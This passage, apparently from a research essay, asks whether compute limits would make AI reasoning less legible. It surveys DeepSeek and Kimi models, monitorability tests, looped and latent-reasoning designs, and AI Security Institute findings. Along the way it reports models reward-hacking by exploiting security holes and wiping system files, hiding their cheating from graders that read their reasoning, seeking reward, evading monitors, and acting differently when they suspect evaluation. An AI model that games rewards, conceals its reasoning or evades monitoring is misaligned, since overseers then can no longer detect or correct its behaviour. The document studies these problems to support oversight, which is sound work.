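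Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 questions, so the model wrote more than five million answers. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek used the most common of many answers to each question. Its reasoning grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Words like "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. The training took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the chip-hours used to pretrain V3.

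The reasoning was also hard to read, as DeepSeek acknowledges. The model mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek thinks this may have come from the pretraining text, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward was the same in any language, so training didn't push the model to stick to one. Korbak and colleagues would expect this from rewarding only the outcome. Still, the reasoning was far from neuralese. A reader who knew both languages, or a monitor with a translator, could presumably have followed much of it.

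DeepSeek then trained R1, a version for public use, in four stages:

1. It took correct and fairly readable answers from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some in a conversational style, and used a language model to rewrite more in the same way. It then trained V3 on a few thousand of these examples.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. If 900 words out of 1,000 were in that language, the model earned an extra 0.9.
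3. It trained the model on about 800,000 examples, after throwing out reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.
4. It did more reinforcement learning, this time also rewarding helpful and harmless answers.

To measure how the language reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, both with and without it. The model's language became steadily more mixed without the reward but stayed consistent when it was included. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly worse. This is the clearest evidence in this case of how keeping language readable affects performance, because only the reward changed.

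The scores of the full-size models are harder to interpret:

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME and coding but lower on the other two tests. DeepSeek attributes the drop after stage 1 to the small number of examples. Too much changed between the two models to tell how much of the remaining gap, if any, came from making the reasoning readable. But the results in the table are consistent with a larger loss from readability at full size than the small experiment suggests. DeepSeek suspects that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what human habits of thought allow.

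DeepSeek accepted this tradeoff mainly for commercial reasons. Its users could see the reasoning, and they found it more engaging when it was consistent and written in the first person. That is mildly reassuring, because a company under a compute limit would have the same reason to keep its models' reasoning readable. The incentive would be much weaker for a company that hid the reasoning from its users, or whose AI worked mostly with other AIs.

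R1's reasoning is easier to follow than R1-Zero's, but it may not be a better guide to what drives the model. The language reward applies only to the choice of words, so it gives the model little reason to hide anything. DeepSeek's safety grader is more worrying. It read the reasoning as well as the answer, so the model could earn more reward by making its reasoning look harmless. Korbak and colleagues warn about this kind of pressure. DeepSeek also cautions that R1's vivid, human-sounding style comes mostly from the company's engineering and may lead users to trust the model too much.

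### The models of 2026

The shortage has continued, and Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". Its recent models still reason in text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that they keep the mixture of experts and GRPO, and compress attention much further. Some layers merge the stored entries for several neighbouring tokens into one and look up only the most relevant merged entries. Others merge the entries for many more tokens and look at all the merged entries. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, and 10% as much memory for stored entries.

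DeepSeek used these savings to make room for more written reasoning. Its instructions require V4 to write out its complete reasoning before it uses any tool, and at the highest setting to record every intermediate step and rejected idea. When V4 uses tools, it keeps all its earlier reasoning in context for the rest of the conversation, whereas its predecessor dropped it whenever the user sent a new message. However, DeepSeek also penalises long reasoning by different amounts in training to produce faster and slower modes, which might teach the model to write in a shorthand that is harder to read.

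In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, which it trained with more reinforcement learning. The model's new two-part design uses 8 billion parameters per token for reading and 16 billion for writing. The model card, reposted in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes it as autoregressive, meaning it generates text one token at a time. According to TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, DeepSeek's technical report describes reward hacking during training, in which agents occasionally exploited newly published security holes or wiped system files in their test environments. Reward hacking is an alignment problem, and readable reasoning helps people notice it.

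Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes it as a mixture-of-experts transformer with 2.8 trillion parameters, whose reasoning users couldn't turn off at launch. i-SCOOP's *Kimi K3* reports that it produced about 130 million tokens on one set of benchmarks, compared with a median of 63 million. The article also notes that K3's output gets sharply worse if the software around it fails to pass back its earlier reasoning. This suggests that K3 relies on what it has written, which is part of what makes a chain of thought useful to a monitor. But the output may also get worse because K3 does badly in any situation it didn't meet in training.

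The design of K3's attention layers could matter for legibility. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that three out of every four keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, updated as each new token arrives, instead of storing an entry for each one. This resembles older LSTM networks, which could carry long hidden computations from word to word. But K3's updates are much simpler than an LSTM's, and its long reasoning still passes through text, so its opaque depth is probably much closer to an ordinary transformer's than to an LSTM's.

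DeepSeek and Moonshot still make models that write out their reasoning in tokens. The readability of that text is harder to judge. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a score from 0 to 4 for whether a person could follow the reasoning without help, and finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish some evidence on this, though they define legibility differently. Anyone with enough chips could apply the same scale to DeepSeek's models, since the company publishes their weights. The resulting scores would be far better evidence of legibility than the fact that the models reason in tokens.

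### Who works on latent reasoning

If a shortage of compute drove developers towards latent reasoning, it should be more common at companies that are short of chips. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is a weak example of this. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a family of looped transformers trained by a team that included many ByteDance researchers, along with others from Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the Mila institute in Quebec. But Zhao and colleagues list ByteDance with Google, Meta and xAI among the companies with "colossal training clusters", so it was hardly the most constrained developer in China.

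Researchers at American companies with ample compute have worked on the same idea. A team at Meta ran the experiment in which GPT-2 reasoned in vectors. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a team led by Google researchers trained small language models with four layers and ran the text through those layers up to 12 times. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of total depth. On simple reasoning tasks, adding depth by looping improved accuracy 1.19 times as much as adding new layers did.

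Looping may not be a good answer to a limit on FLOP. A four-layer model that runs 12 times has the parameters of a four-layer model but does roughly as many calculations as a 48-layer one. This saves memory more than compute, so it would suit developers with small chips or slow links better than developers under a FLOP limit. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that giving looped models more steps doesn't reliably improve their answers, especially in the Ouro family.

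Developers with plenty of compute and developers with limited compute have both explored latent reasoning, but the constrained ones haven't built it into their main models. Large-scale reinforcement learning did make reasoning less readable, but it came first from OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. OpenAI released its first reasoning model four months before DeepSeek released R1.

### Why a chip shortage differs from a pause

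Chinese developers still had access to advanced chips despite the export controls. DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, Chinese companies have rented restricted chips in data centres abroad, and US prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling chips into China. Developers were short of compute, but much less so than a strict reading of the rules would suggest, so the case is a weak guide to what a severe limit would do.

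Chinese companies could also follow the American ones. OpenAI's first reasoning model showed that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth trying. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's training data included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't add them on purpose. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is only three to six months behind the best models at reasoning. Following others may have done as much as better algorithms to keep that delay short, so it isn't good evidence that delays would be equally short under a worldwide limit.

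The Chinese labs were following the leaders, which also weakens their case as evidence *against* the second premise. A company trying to catch up has good reason to copy a design that already works, and the leaders had built models that reasoned in text. If a pause stopped the leaders too, nobody would be ahead to copy, and companies might have more reason to try something different, but we can't tell from the Chinese case whether they would.

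Finally, a shortage makes large training runs expensive but doesn't forbid them, as a cap would. By the usual formula, pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times as much as V3. Moonshot both scaled up and improved its methods. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* reports that K3 improved scaling efficiency by about 2.5x over the previous model, but K3 is also much larger than V3 or V4-Pro.

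A company facing a shortage can also try to end it. DeepSeek has worked hard to adapt its software to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, and TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that it has released the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on them. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, writes that Chinese chips have been used successfully to run models, but that training models on them is still difficult. Even so, Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. Under a legal cap on training runs, more chips wouldn't let a company train a larger model, so some of the effort that now goes into ending the shortage might go into algorithms instead. In that respect, the Chinese case may understate how much a pause would redirect research.

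### Two arms treaties

Arms treaties are legal caps, so they fill part of that gap. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and their guns to 8 inches, but it didn't limit their number. The navies responded by building cruisers up to the maximum size. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to a second treaty that limited them to 18, 15 and 12 heavy cruisers respectively.

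The 1922 treaty also made aircraft carriers more attractive. It limited the United States and Britain to 135,000 tons of carriers each, but navies had so few that this left plenty of room to build. It let countries convert some of the large warships they could no longer finish, and the United States turned two battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan made similar conversions. Carriers turned out to be more powerful than the ships they replaced, which is the outcome that opponents of a compute limit fear. But navies had been experimenting with carriers before 1922, so the treaty probably sped up a change already under way.

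In SALT I, signed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The United States had 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 on land and was allowed more on submarines than the United States. The agreement didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry. By the late 1970s, the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles, for a total of roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers. The Soviet Union followed with missiles that carried up to ten warheads.

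The warhead case is close to a run cap that doesn't restrict algorithms, since both sides got more out of each unit they were allowed. But it has the same timing problem as the carriers. The United States began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, two years before the freeze, so the agreement allowed this change but didn't start it.

Both treaties support the first premise, particularly where a substitute already existed and the treaty didn't restrict it. They provide no evidence on the second, because navies understood their carriers about as well as their battleships, and neither kind of ship chose its own actions. The nearest parallel is the shift to more warheads per missile, which made it harder for each side to check what the other had, since satellites could count missile silos but couldn't see how many warheads were inside each missile. But that is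 a problem of measuring an arsenal rather than of legibility.

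## Experiments on what keeps a model's reasoning readable

When Chinese labs ran short of chips, their hardware, training methods and commercial incentives all changed at once, so it is hard to tell which changes affected how readable their models' reasoning was. Experiments can vary one factor at a time. Published experiments mostly concern things a compute limit might change: how large models are, whether they can reason in vectors, and how much reinforcement learning they get.

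### Measuring what a monitor can detect

OpenAI researchers built the test suite behind much of this work in late 2025. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and a monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer.
- In a process test, a problem has several possible routes to a solution, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took.
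- In an outcome-property test, the monitor looks for some feature of the result, such as cheating.

The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 20% of honest answers scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only the model's actions, and the leading models of the time were mostly but not perfectly monitorable. Intervention tests can be noisy because a model may answer correctly after a hint by luck. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the test data and a filter that reduces this noise.

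In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Google DeepMind researchers used a simpler method, giving a language model a standard prompt to grade existing chains of thought on legibility and coverage. They checked the grader by deliberately spoiling some of the text. Several leading models scored highly on hard problems. The scores measure how readable a model's reasoning is by default, which may be very different from how readable it would be if the model were trying to hide something.

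### Smaller models that reason for longer

In OpenAI's tests, longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. The result most relevant to compute limits is that a developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, get about the same performance and give the monitor more reasoning to examine. However, running the smaller model takes more compute in total.

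A made-up example shows how this could happen. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters that solves a problem in 1,000 tokens uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Suppose a model with 20 billion parameters needs 10,000 tokens to solve the same problem. It uses about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, twice as much, and leaves ten times as much text to read. If both models learned from the same amount of text, the smaller one took a fifth as much compute to train.

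A run cap would make this exchange more attractive, because it limits training but not the compute developers use to run the model. A total compute cap would make it less attractive. So at least one likely response to a run cap produces models that are more legible than equally capable models produced by scaling would have been.

How far developers could take this is less clear. By the earlier estimates, 1,000 times as much reasoning helps about as much as 100 times as much training compute. At that rate, a developer capped at a tenth of the frontier's training compute would need about 30 times as much reasoning to make up the difference. That might be affordable for a few valuable tasks, but probably not for most uses of AI. Some tasks also depend on knowledge that a small model never learned and can't gain by reasoning longer.

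### Pretraining and unwritten reasoning

Larger models may also be harder to monitor because they can do more without writing anything down. A November 2026 OpenAI study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues examines two proxies for monitorability. The first is how well a model solves problems when it has to answer immediately, since a monitor may have nothing to read if the model doesn't need written steps. The second is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning text should look like, since a model with that ability might be able to make the text misleading. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect.

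The study finds that as models' perplexity after pretraining falls, their ability to reason without a chain of thought improves closely in step. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence and finds a strong correlation. Correlations across released models are weaker evidence than an experiment, because newer models usually also differ from older ones in architecture and training data.

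Models' ability to reason without writing it out is still limited. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. It measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes, and the horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. A plan that would take a person several days is well beyond that horizon, though some harmful decisions might be within it.

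These findings suggest that a cap on pretraining would help preserve readable reasoning. In the earlier example, compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 6x a year. If compute froze while algorithms kept improving at that rate, effective compute would grow at 56% of its old logarithmic rate. Assuming each doubling of the horizon takes the same multiple of effective compute, the horizon would then double about every 1.8 years instead of every year. After four years it would be about 14 minutes, compared with 48 minutes without the cap.

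The cap slows the trend but doesn't stop it, because better algorithms also lower perplexity. If a capped developer eventually uses them to match the perplexity of an uncapped developer's model, its own model will probably be just as good at unwritten reasoning. In that case, the cap's benefit is extra years in which the most capable models still have to write their reasoning down. A limit on perplexity, of the kind OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested, would restrict unwritten reasoning more directly.

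The results on size and controllability point the same way, though less strongly. In a March 2026 study, OpenAI compared different-sized models from two open families. Larger models were somewhat better at controlling their chains of thought, but the effect tapered off at the largest sizes. Overall, models were surprisingly bad at it. OpenAI considers this good news because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it.

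### How models reason in vectors

People who worry about illegible AI usually have latent reasoning in mind as the substitute. The best-known design is Coconut, which Meta researchers tried on GPT-2. They first taught the model to write out solutions step by step. Then they replaced the first written step with vectors and trained the model to solve problems that way. They repeated this with the second step, and so on, until most or all of the written reasoning was gone.

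Coconut used far fewer reasoning steps than written reasoning. It was at least as accurate on logic puzzles, but it solved about 34% of school mathematics problems, compared with about 43% for a model that wrote out its steps. A method that works at GPT-2's size can also easily fail in a model a thousand times larger.

The main practical difficulty with latent reasoning is training. An ordinary transformer learns quickly because the whole training text exists in advance. If a solution has 1,000 tokens, the chips can process all of them at once, predicting each token from the ones before it. A latent reasoner needs the vector from each pass before it can start the next, so 1,000 latent steps take 1,000 passes in sequence, and expensive chips would sit idle much of the time. The training signal then has to travel back through all the passes, which takes a lot of memory and can make learning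 unstable.

This matters less in reinforcement learning, where even an ordinary model has to generate its attempts one token at a time. An ordinary model still has some advantage, because the chips can process the whole text of a finished attempt at once to update the model. But if a compute limit moved work from pretraining to reinforcement learning, it would probably weaken one of the main reasons developers have stayed with text.

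The same feature that makes latent reasoning hard to train in parallel also makes it hard to read. Choosing a word breaks the chain of small adjustments that gradient descent relies on, since "cat" can't become 1% more like "dog". Training can therefore change how likely a model is to write a word, but it can't gradually change the word's meaning to suit the next step, as it can with a vector. Redwood Research considers this gradual change an especially likely way for a model's intermediate steps to lose any meaning people would recognise. Reinforcement learning on text can also change how models use words, but it mostly searches among text the pretrained model might already have written.

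### Models that repeat their layers

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, are a milder design. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, by machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, explains how several of them work. One from 2025 has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. It passes each token through two opening layers, then repeatedly through a block of four, and finally through two closing layers. A token therefore goes through 36 layers with 8 loops and 260 layers with 64 loops.

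The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could later choose how much computation to use. More loops improved results in mathematics and programming, while scores on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight. The model still writes tokens and can write a chain of thought. Each loop happens within the processing of a single token, so chips can train on a whole text in parallel, as with an ordinary transformer, though they must finish each loop before starting the next.

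Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, sends text through its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that further passes slowed training and made it less stable, for little gain. Looping mainly saves memory, but it may also save a little compute. SMELT, a September 2026 study, made its looped models narrower so that they did as much computation per token as ordinary ones, and estimated that the looped models needed 6.8–18% less training compute to predict text equally well. At the sixfold annual rate of algorithmic progress, that saving equals two to six weeks of progress. Developers would probably take such a gain with or without a cap.

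Another recent design, the full-bandwidth transformer, writes tokens normally but also passes the final vector from each token to the next. In a 1-billion-parameter model, this shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without reducing accuracy. The effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. Raschka notes that they didn't check whether the shorter reasoning was less faithful.

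### Comparing designs by opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the number of steps in a row a model can take before it has to write a token, and it gives a common scale for comparing these designs. In the simplest version, each layer counts as one step, so a transformer with 100 layers can take about 100 steps. If it makes 1,000 latent passes before writing, it can take about 100,000.

| Design, with 100 layers | Steps before readable text |
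|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 |
| Transformer looped twice | 200 |
| Transformer looped 32 times | 3,200 |
| Older recurrent network, 10,000-token text | about 10,100 |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 passes | 100,000 |

The recurrent network's total comes from adding its number of layers to the length of the text, because a hidden computation can only move up a layer or along to the next token. A latent reasoner's total is much larger because its hidden computation can also return to the bottom layer and go through the layers again.

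Counting layers works only if everyone agrees on what a layer is, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues count simple operations instead. Adding four numbers takes two steps, for example, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. By this method, a toy network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units has a depth of 9. Redwood Research gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

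depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ *width* + log₂ *length* + 17)

Width is the size of the vectors, and length is the number of tokens in the text. Both logarithms are rounded up. For 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600.

According to Redwood, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly over recent years and mostly follows the number of layers. Developers have added reasoning steps by having models write more. This is reassuring about scaling as it has worked so far, because even a much larger transformer of the usual kind would be only a little deeper.

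The measure takes some judgement to use. Kimi K3's attention layers give it more depth per layer than a standard transformer, which Redwood finds somewhat concerning. DeepSeek's V4-Pro also scores high, but Redwood attributes this to its own definition of depth, which counts long chains of very small calculations that do little computing. Depth also measures only how much hidden reasoning a design allows, which may be far more than a model uses.

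In diffusion models, which write a rough draft of a whole passage and revise it repeatedly, small design choices can affect how readable the reasoning is. If only words pass from one draft to the next, the depth stays low, though the half-finished drafts may be hard to follow. Google's DiffusionGemma also passes vectors between drafts, so its depth is high. Google researchers report that they can often work out what those vectors mean. Redwood welcomes this result but expects such interpretation methods to work less well as models grow, and doubts that they can fully replace readable text.

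### Whether deeper models are harder to monitor

In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested whether extra depth makes models less monitorable. They used Ouro, the looped family that includes models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters. They could run each model with four, six or eight loops while keeping its parameters and training the same.

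In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. The other three gave the model a condition it was supposed to take into account. A monitor checked whether the chain of thought revealed that this information had shaped the answer. To score the monitor, the researchers estimated what share of the correct answers depended on the extra information. If a model solves 40% of problems without it and 80% with it, at least half of the successes with it depended on it. A monitor that flags 30% of those successes therefore scores 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

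The clearest declines came when instructions told the model to keep quiet about what had influenced it. These are the smaller model's scores:

| Subject | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the scores from reading the chain of thought stayed fairly steady. The declines were unrelated to changes in the models' accuracy, so poorer performance doesn't seem to explain them. Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped ones were systematically less monitorable.

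The experiment gives limited support to the idea that hidden depth reduces monitorability, and none to the idea that looping ruins it. Ouro models normally run four loops, so running them at eight might have changed what they wrote for reasons unrelated to having room for hidden reasoning. The logic result is based on only 50 questions with four attempts each. The models are also small, and their looped designs are far shallower than a full latent reasoner, for which there is no comparable test.

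The question has attracted attention because The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks looping is likely but doubts that it has done much to obscure Astra's reasoning, while Redwood thinks greater depth may have obscured it a good deal. Astra differs from earlier models in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of depth.

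### Reinforcement learning and readable text

Reinforcement learning could make a model's reasoning harder to read, change what the model is trying to achieve, or do both. A study of one danger can be misleading about the other.

The results on readability are mixed. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale of late 2025 had not materially reduced what monitors could detect. OpenAI's March 2026 study found that controllability fell quickly as models got more post-training, which is a good sign, but the November study found that reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can increase it. The two findings are compatible if the type of training matters more than the amount. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) supports that reading, since it finds that training on problems with checkable answers sometimes makes reasoning more monitorable without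 anyone intending it, depending on the training data. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained with the same kind of reward, but its reasoning mixed English and Chinese.

What developers reward clearly affects how readable a model's reasoning stays. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a test from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed a small training run in which the reward system could see the model's reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks in which the model cheated without mentioning it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% less common. In a comparable run where the reward system could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

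If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the damage was therefore new cheating that a reader of the reasoning would have missed. Both runs used reinforcement learning, so the comparison suggests that pressure on the reasoning text was the cause. Korbak and colleagues warned about this pressure, and developers can avoid it whether or not there is a pause.

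A compute limit might still affect how much pressure developers put on a model's reasoning. A cap on total compute would give them more reason to penalise long chains of thought, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) includes compression among the kinds of training that can make reasoning harder to monitor. A cap on individual training runs would have the opposite effect if it led developers to rely on long reasoning instead of larger models.

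The same paper tests a way to restore readability. It adds a stage of post-training that aims to make the chain of thought informative without using feedback from any monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately degraded. In ordinary models, it also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks. If it works on frontier models, a loss of readability caused by reinforcement learning may be reversible, but a loss caused by switching to latent reasoning would be harder to undo this way because there would be less text to improve.

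### Reinforcement learning and motives

A model can write readable reasoning while pursuing the wrong goal. Many researchers worry that models will pursue reward itself. A reward-seeking model tries to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which usually looks the same as doing what the user wants.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found a way to separate the two. They trained models on made-up documents that described what the grader preferred. If a model starts using a certain style of Python code after the documents lead it to believe the grader likes that style, it could be trying to please the grader, or it could have concluded that users like the style too. The researchers therefore instilled two conflicting beliefs, one about what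 the grader wanted and another about what users or developers wanted, so that the model had to choose whose preference to follow.

The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a single reinforcement learning run, none of which had safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Only the amount of training differed, so this is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach models to seek reward. However, it comes from one run of one model, and later versions may just have been better at acting on what they had learned from the documents. Safety training might also have changed the result. The finding is evidence that the model's motives changed, but it doesn't imply that the model hid its reasoning or became less legible.

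Other work tries to explain why such traits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is 1 if an attempt has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is how strongly training reinforces that attempt, and Cov is their covariance, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's attempts use terse reasoning, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 40% of the rest. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to success, with no separate reward for terseness, the covariance is 0.05 and the average reinforcement is 0.5. The share of terse attempts then rises by 0.05 / 0.5, or ten percentage points.

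The researchers first checked this in a toy system trained with GRPO, the method DeepSeek uses. Reward depended only on the quality of an action. They added a trait that had no effect on reward. It spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among poor ones, and the equation tracked the change closely. If no action had the trait at the start, it never appeared. They then extended the work to small language models, which are still very different from the systems a pause would affect.

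In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical framework to ask which strategies training favours when it covers many kinds of task. If training is split evenly across 100 types of task, each with its own trick for scoring well, only 1% of the training reinforces any one trick. A habit of working out what the grader checks can help with all 100, so training can reinforce it on every type of task. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favours general strategies like this one, including reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user asked is also a general strategy, and would spread for the same reason wherever it scored just as well.

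A rule that froze pretraining but let reinforcement learning grow could therefore make reward-seeking more common, particularly if developers added many new kinds of task to get more out of the same base model. Models' motives would change within the current paradigm, and their reasoning might stay in ordinary words. Being able to read that reasoning would then matter more, because there would be more bad behaviour to catch, but developers would also be more tempted to train away the words that reveal it.

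## Whether AI is becoming less legible without any pause

No rule has yet capped training runs at the leading AI companies, so their recent models are a natural test of the third premise, that without a pause AI would not become less legible, or not as soon. One way AI could become less legible is for language models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which is already happening. Another is for companies to replace language models with systems that don't reason in text at all. That approach has attracted several billion dollars but hasn't yet produced a serious rival to language models.

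### What the UK institute measured

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might deteriorate. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that some properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than the institute had expected. The newest models in their comparison included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and one code-named Derwent, whose developer they don't identify.

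In one test of how much models can do without visible reasoning, the institute gave them mathematics problems and allowed no written working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings. The best model tested earlier had reached only about six minutes.

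Going from six minutes to 40 would take about 2.7 years at the yearly doubling that Redwood Research found for unwritten reasoning. The comparison is loose, because Redwood used many kinds of task and the institute used only mathematics. When the institute first tested Astra, it also warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. Solving a 40-minute mathematics problem is also different from spending 40 minutes planning how to deceive someone, so the 40-minute figure is better evidence of a trend than of what Astra could plan in secret.

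In another test, models had to leave particular things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and the institute has no figures on how often they do anything similar in ordinary use. In simulated sandboxes with weak protection, where a monitor had access only to the models' actions, recent models also evaded it more often than earlier ones had.

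Models sometimes behave differently when they suspect they are being watched. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told about a monitor. These changes in behavior make test results harder to interpret, including the reassuring ones. But Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought that evaluators were reading it, so a model's reasoning can still reveal the suspicion that makes that reasoning less trustworthy.

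The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Why models are writing less down

The companies' own test results match the institute's. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI's model card for Astra, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. According to the card, even monitors that see the full context do significantly worse with Astra than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

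The card also gives success rates for models asked to control their reasoning. For chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated models' inability to do this as a safeguard.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes the decline in legibility to several causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between text they may correct and reasoning they would rather leave alone. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. And better pretraining lets them solve more problems without writing anything, which is why OpenAI's November study predicts that monitoring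 will get harder as models scale.

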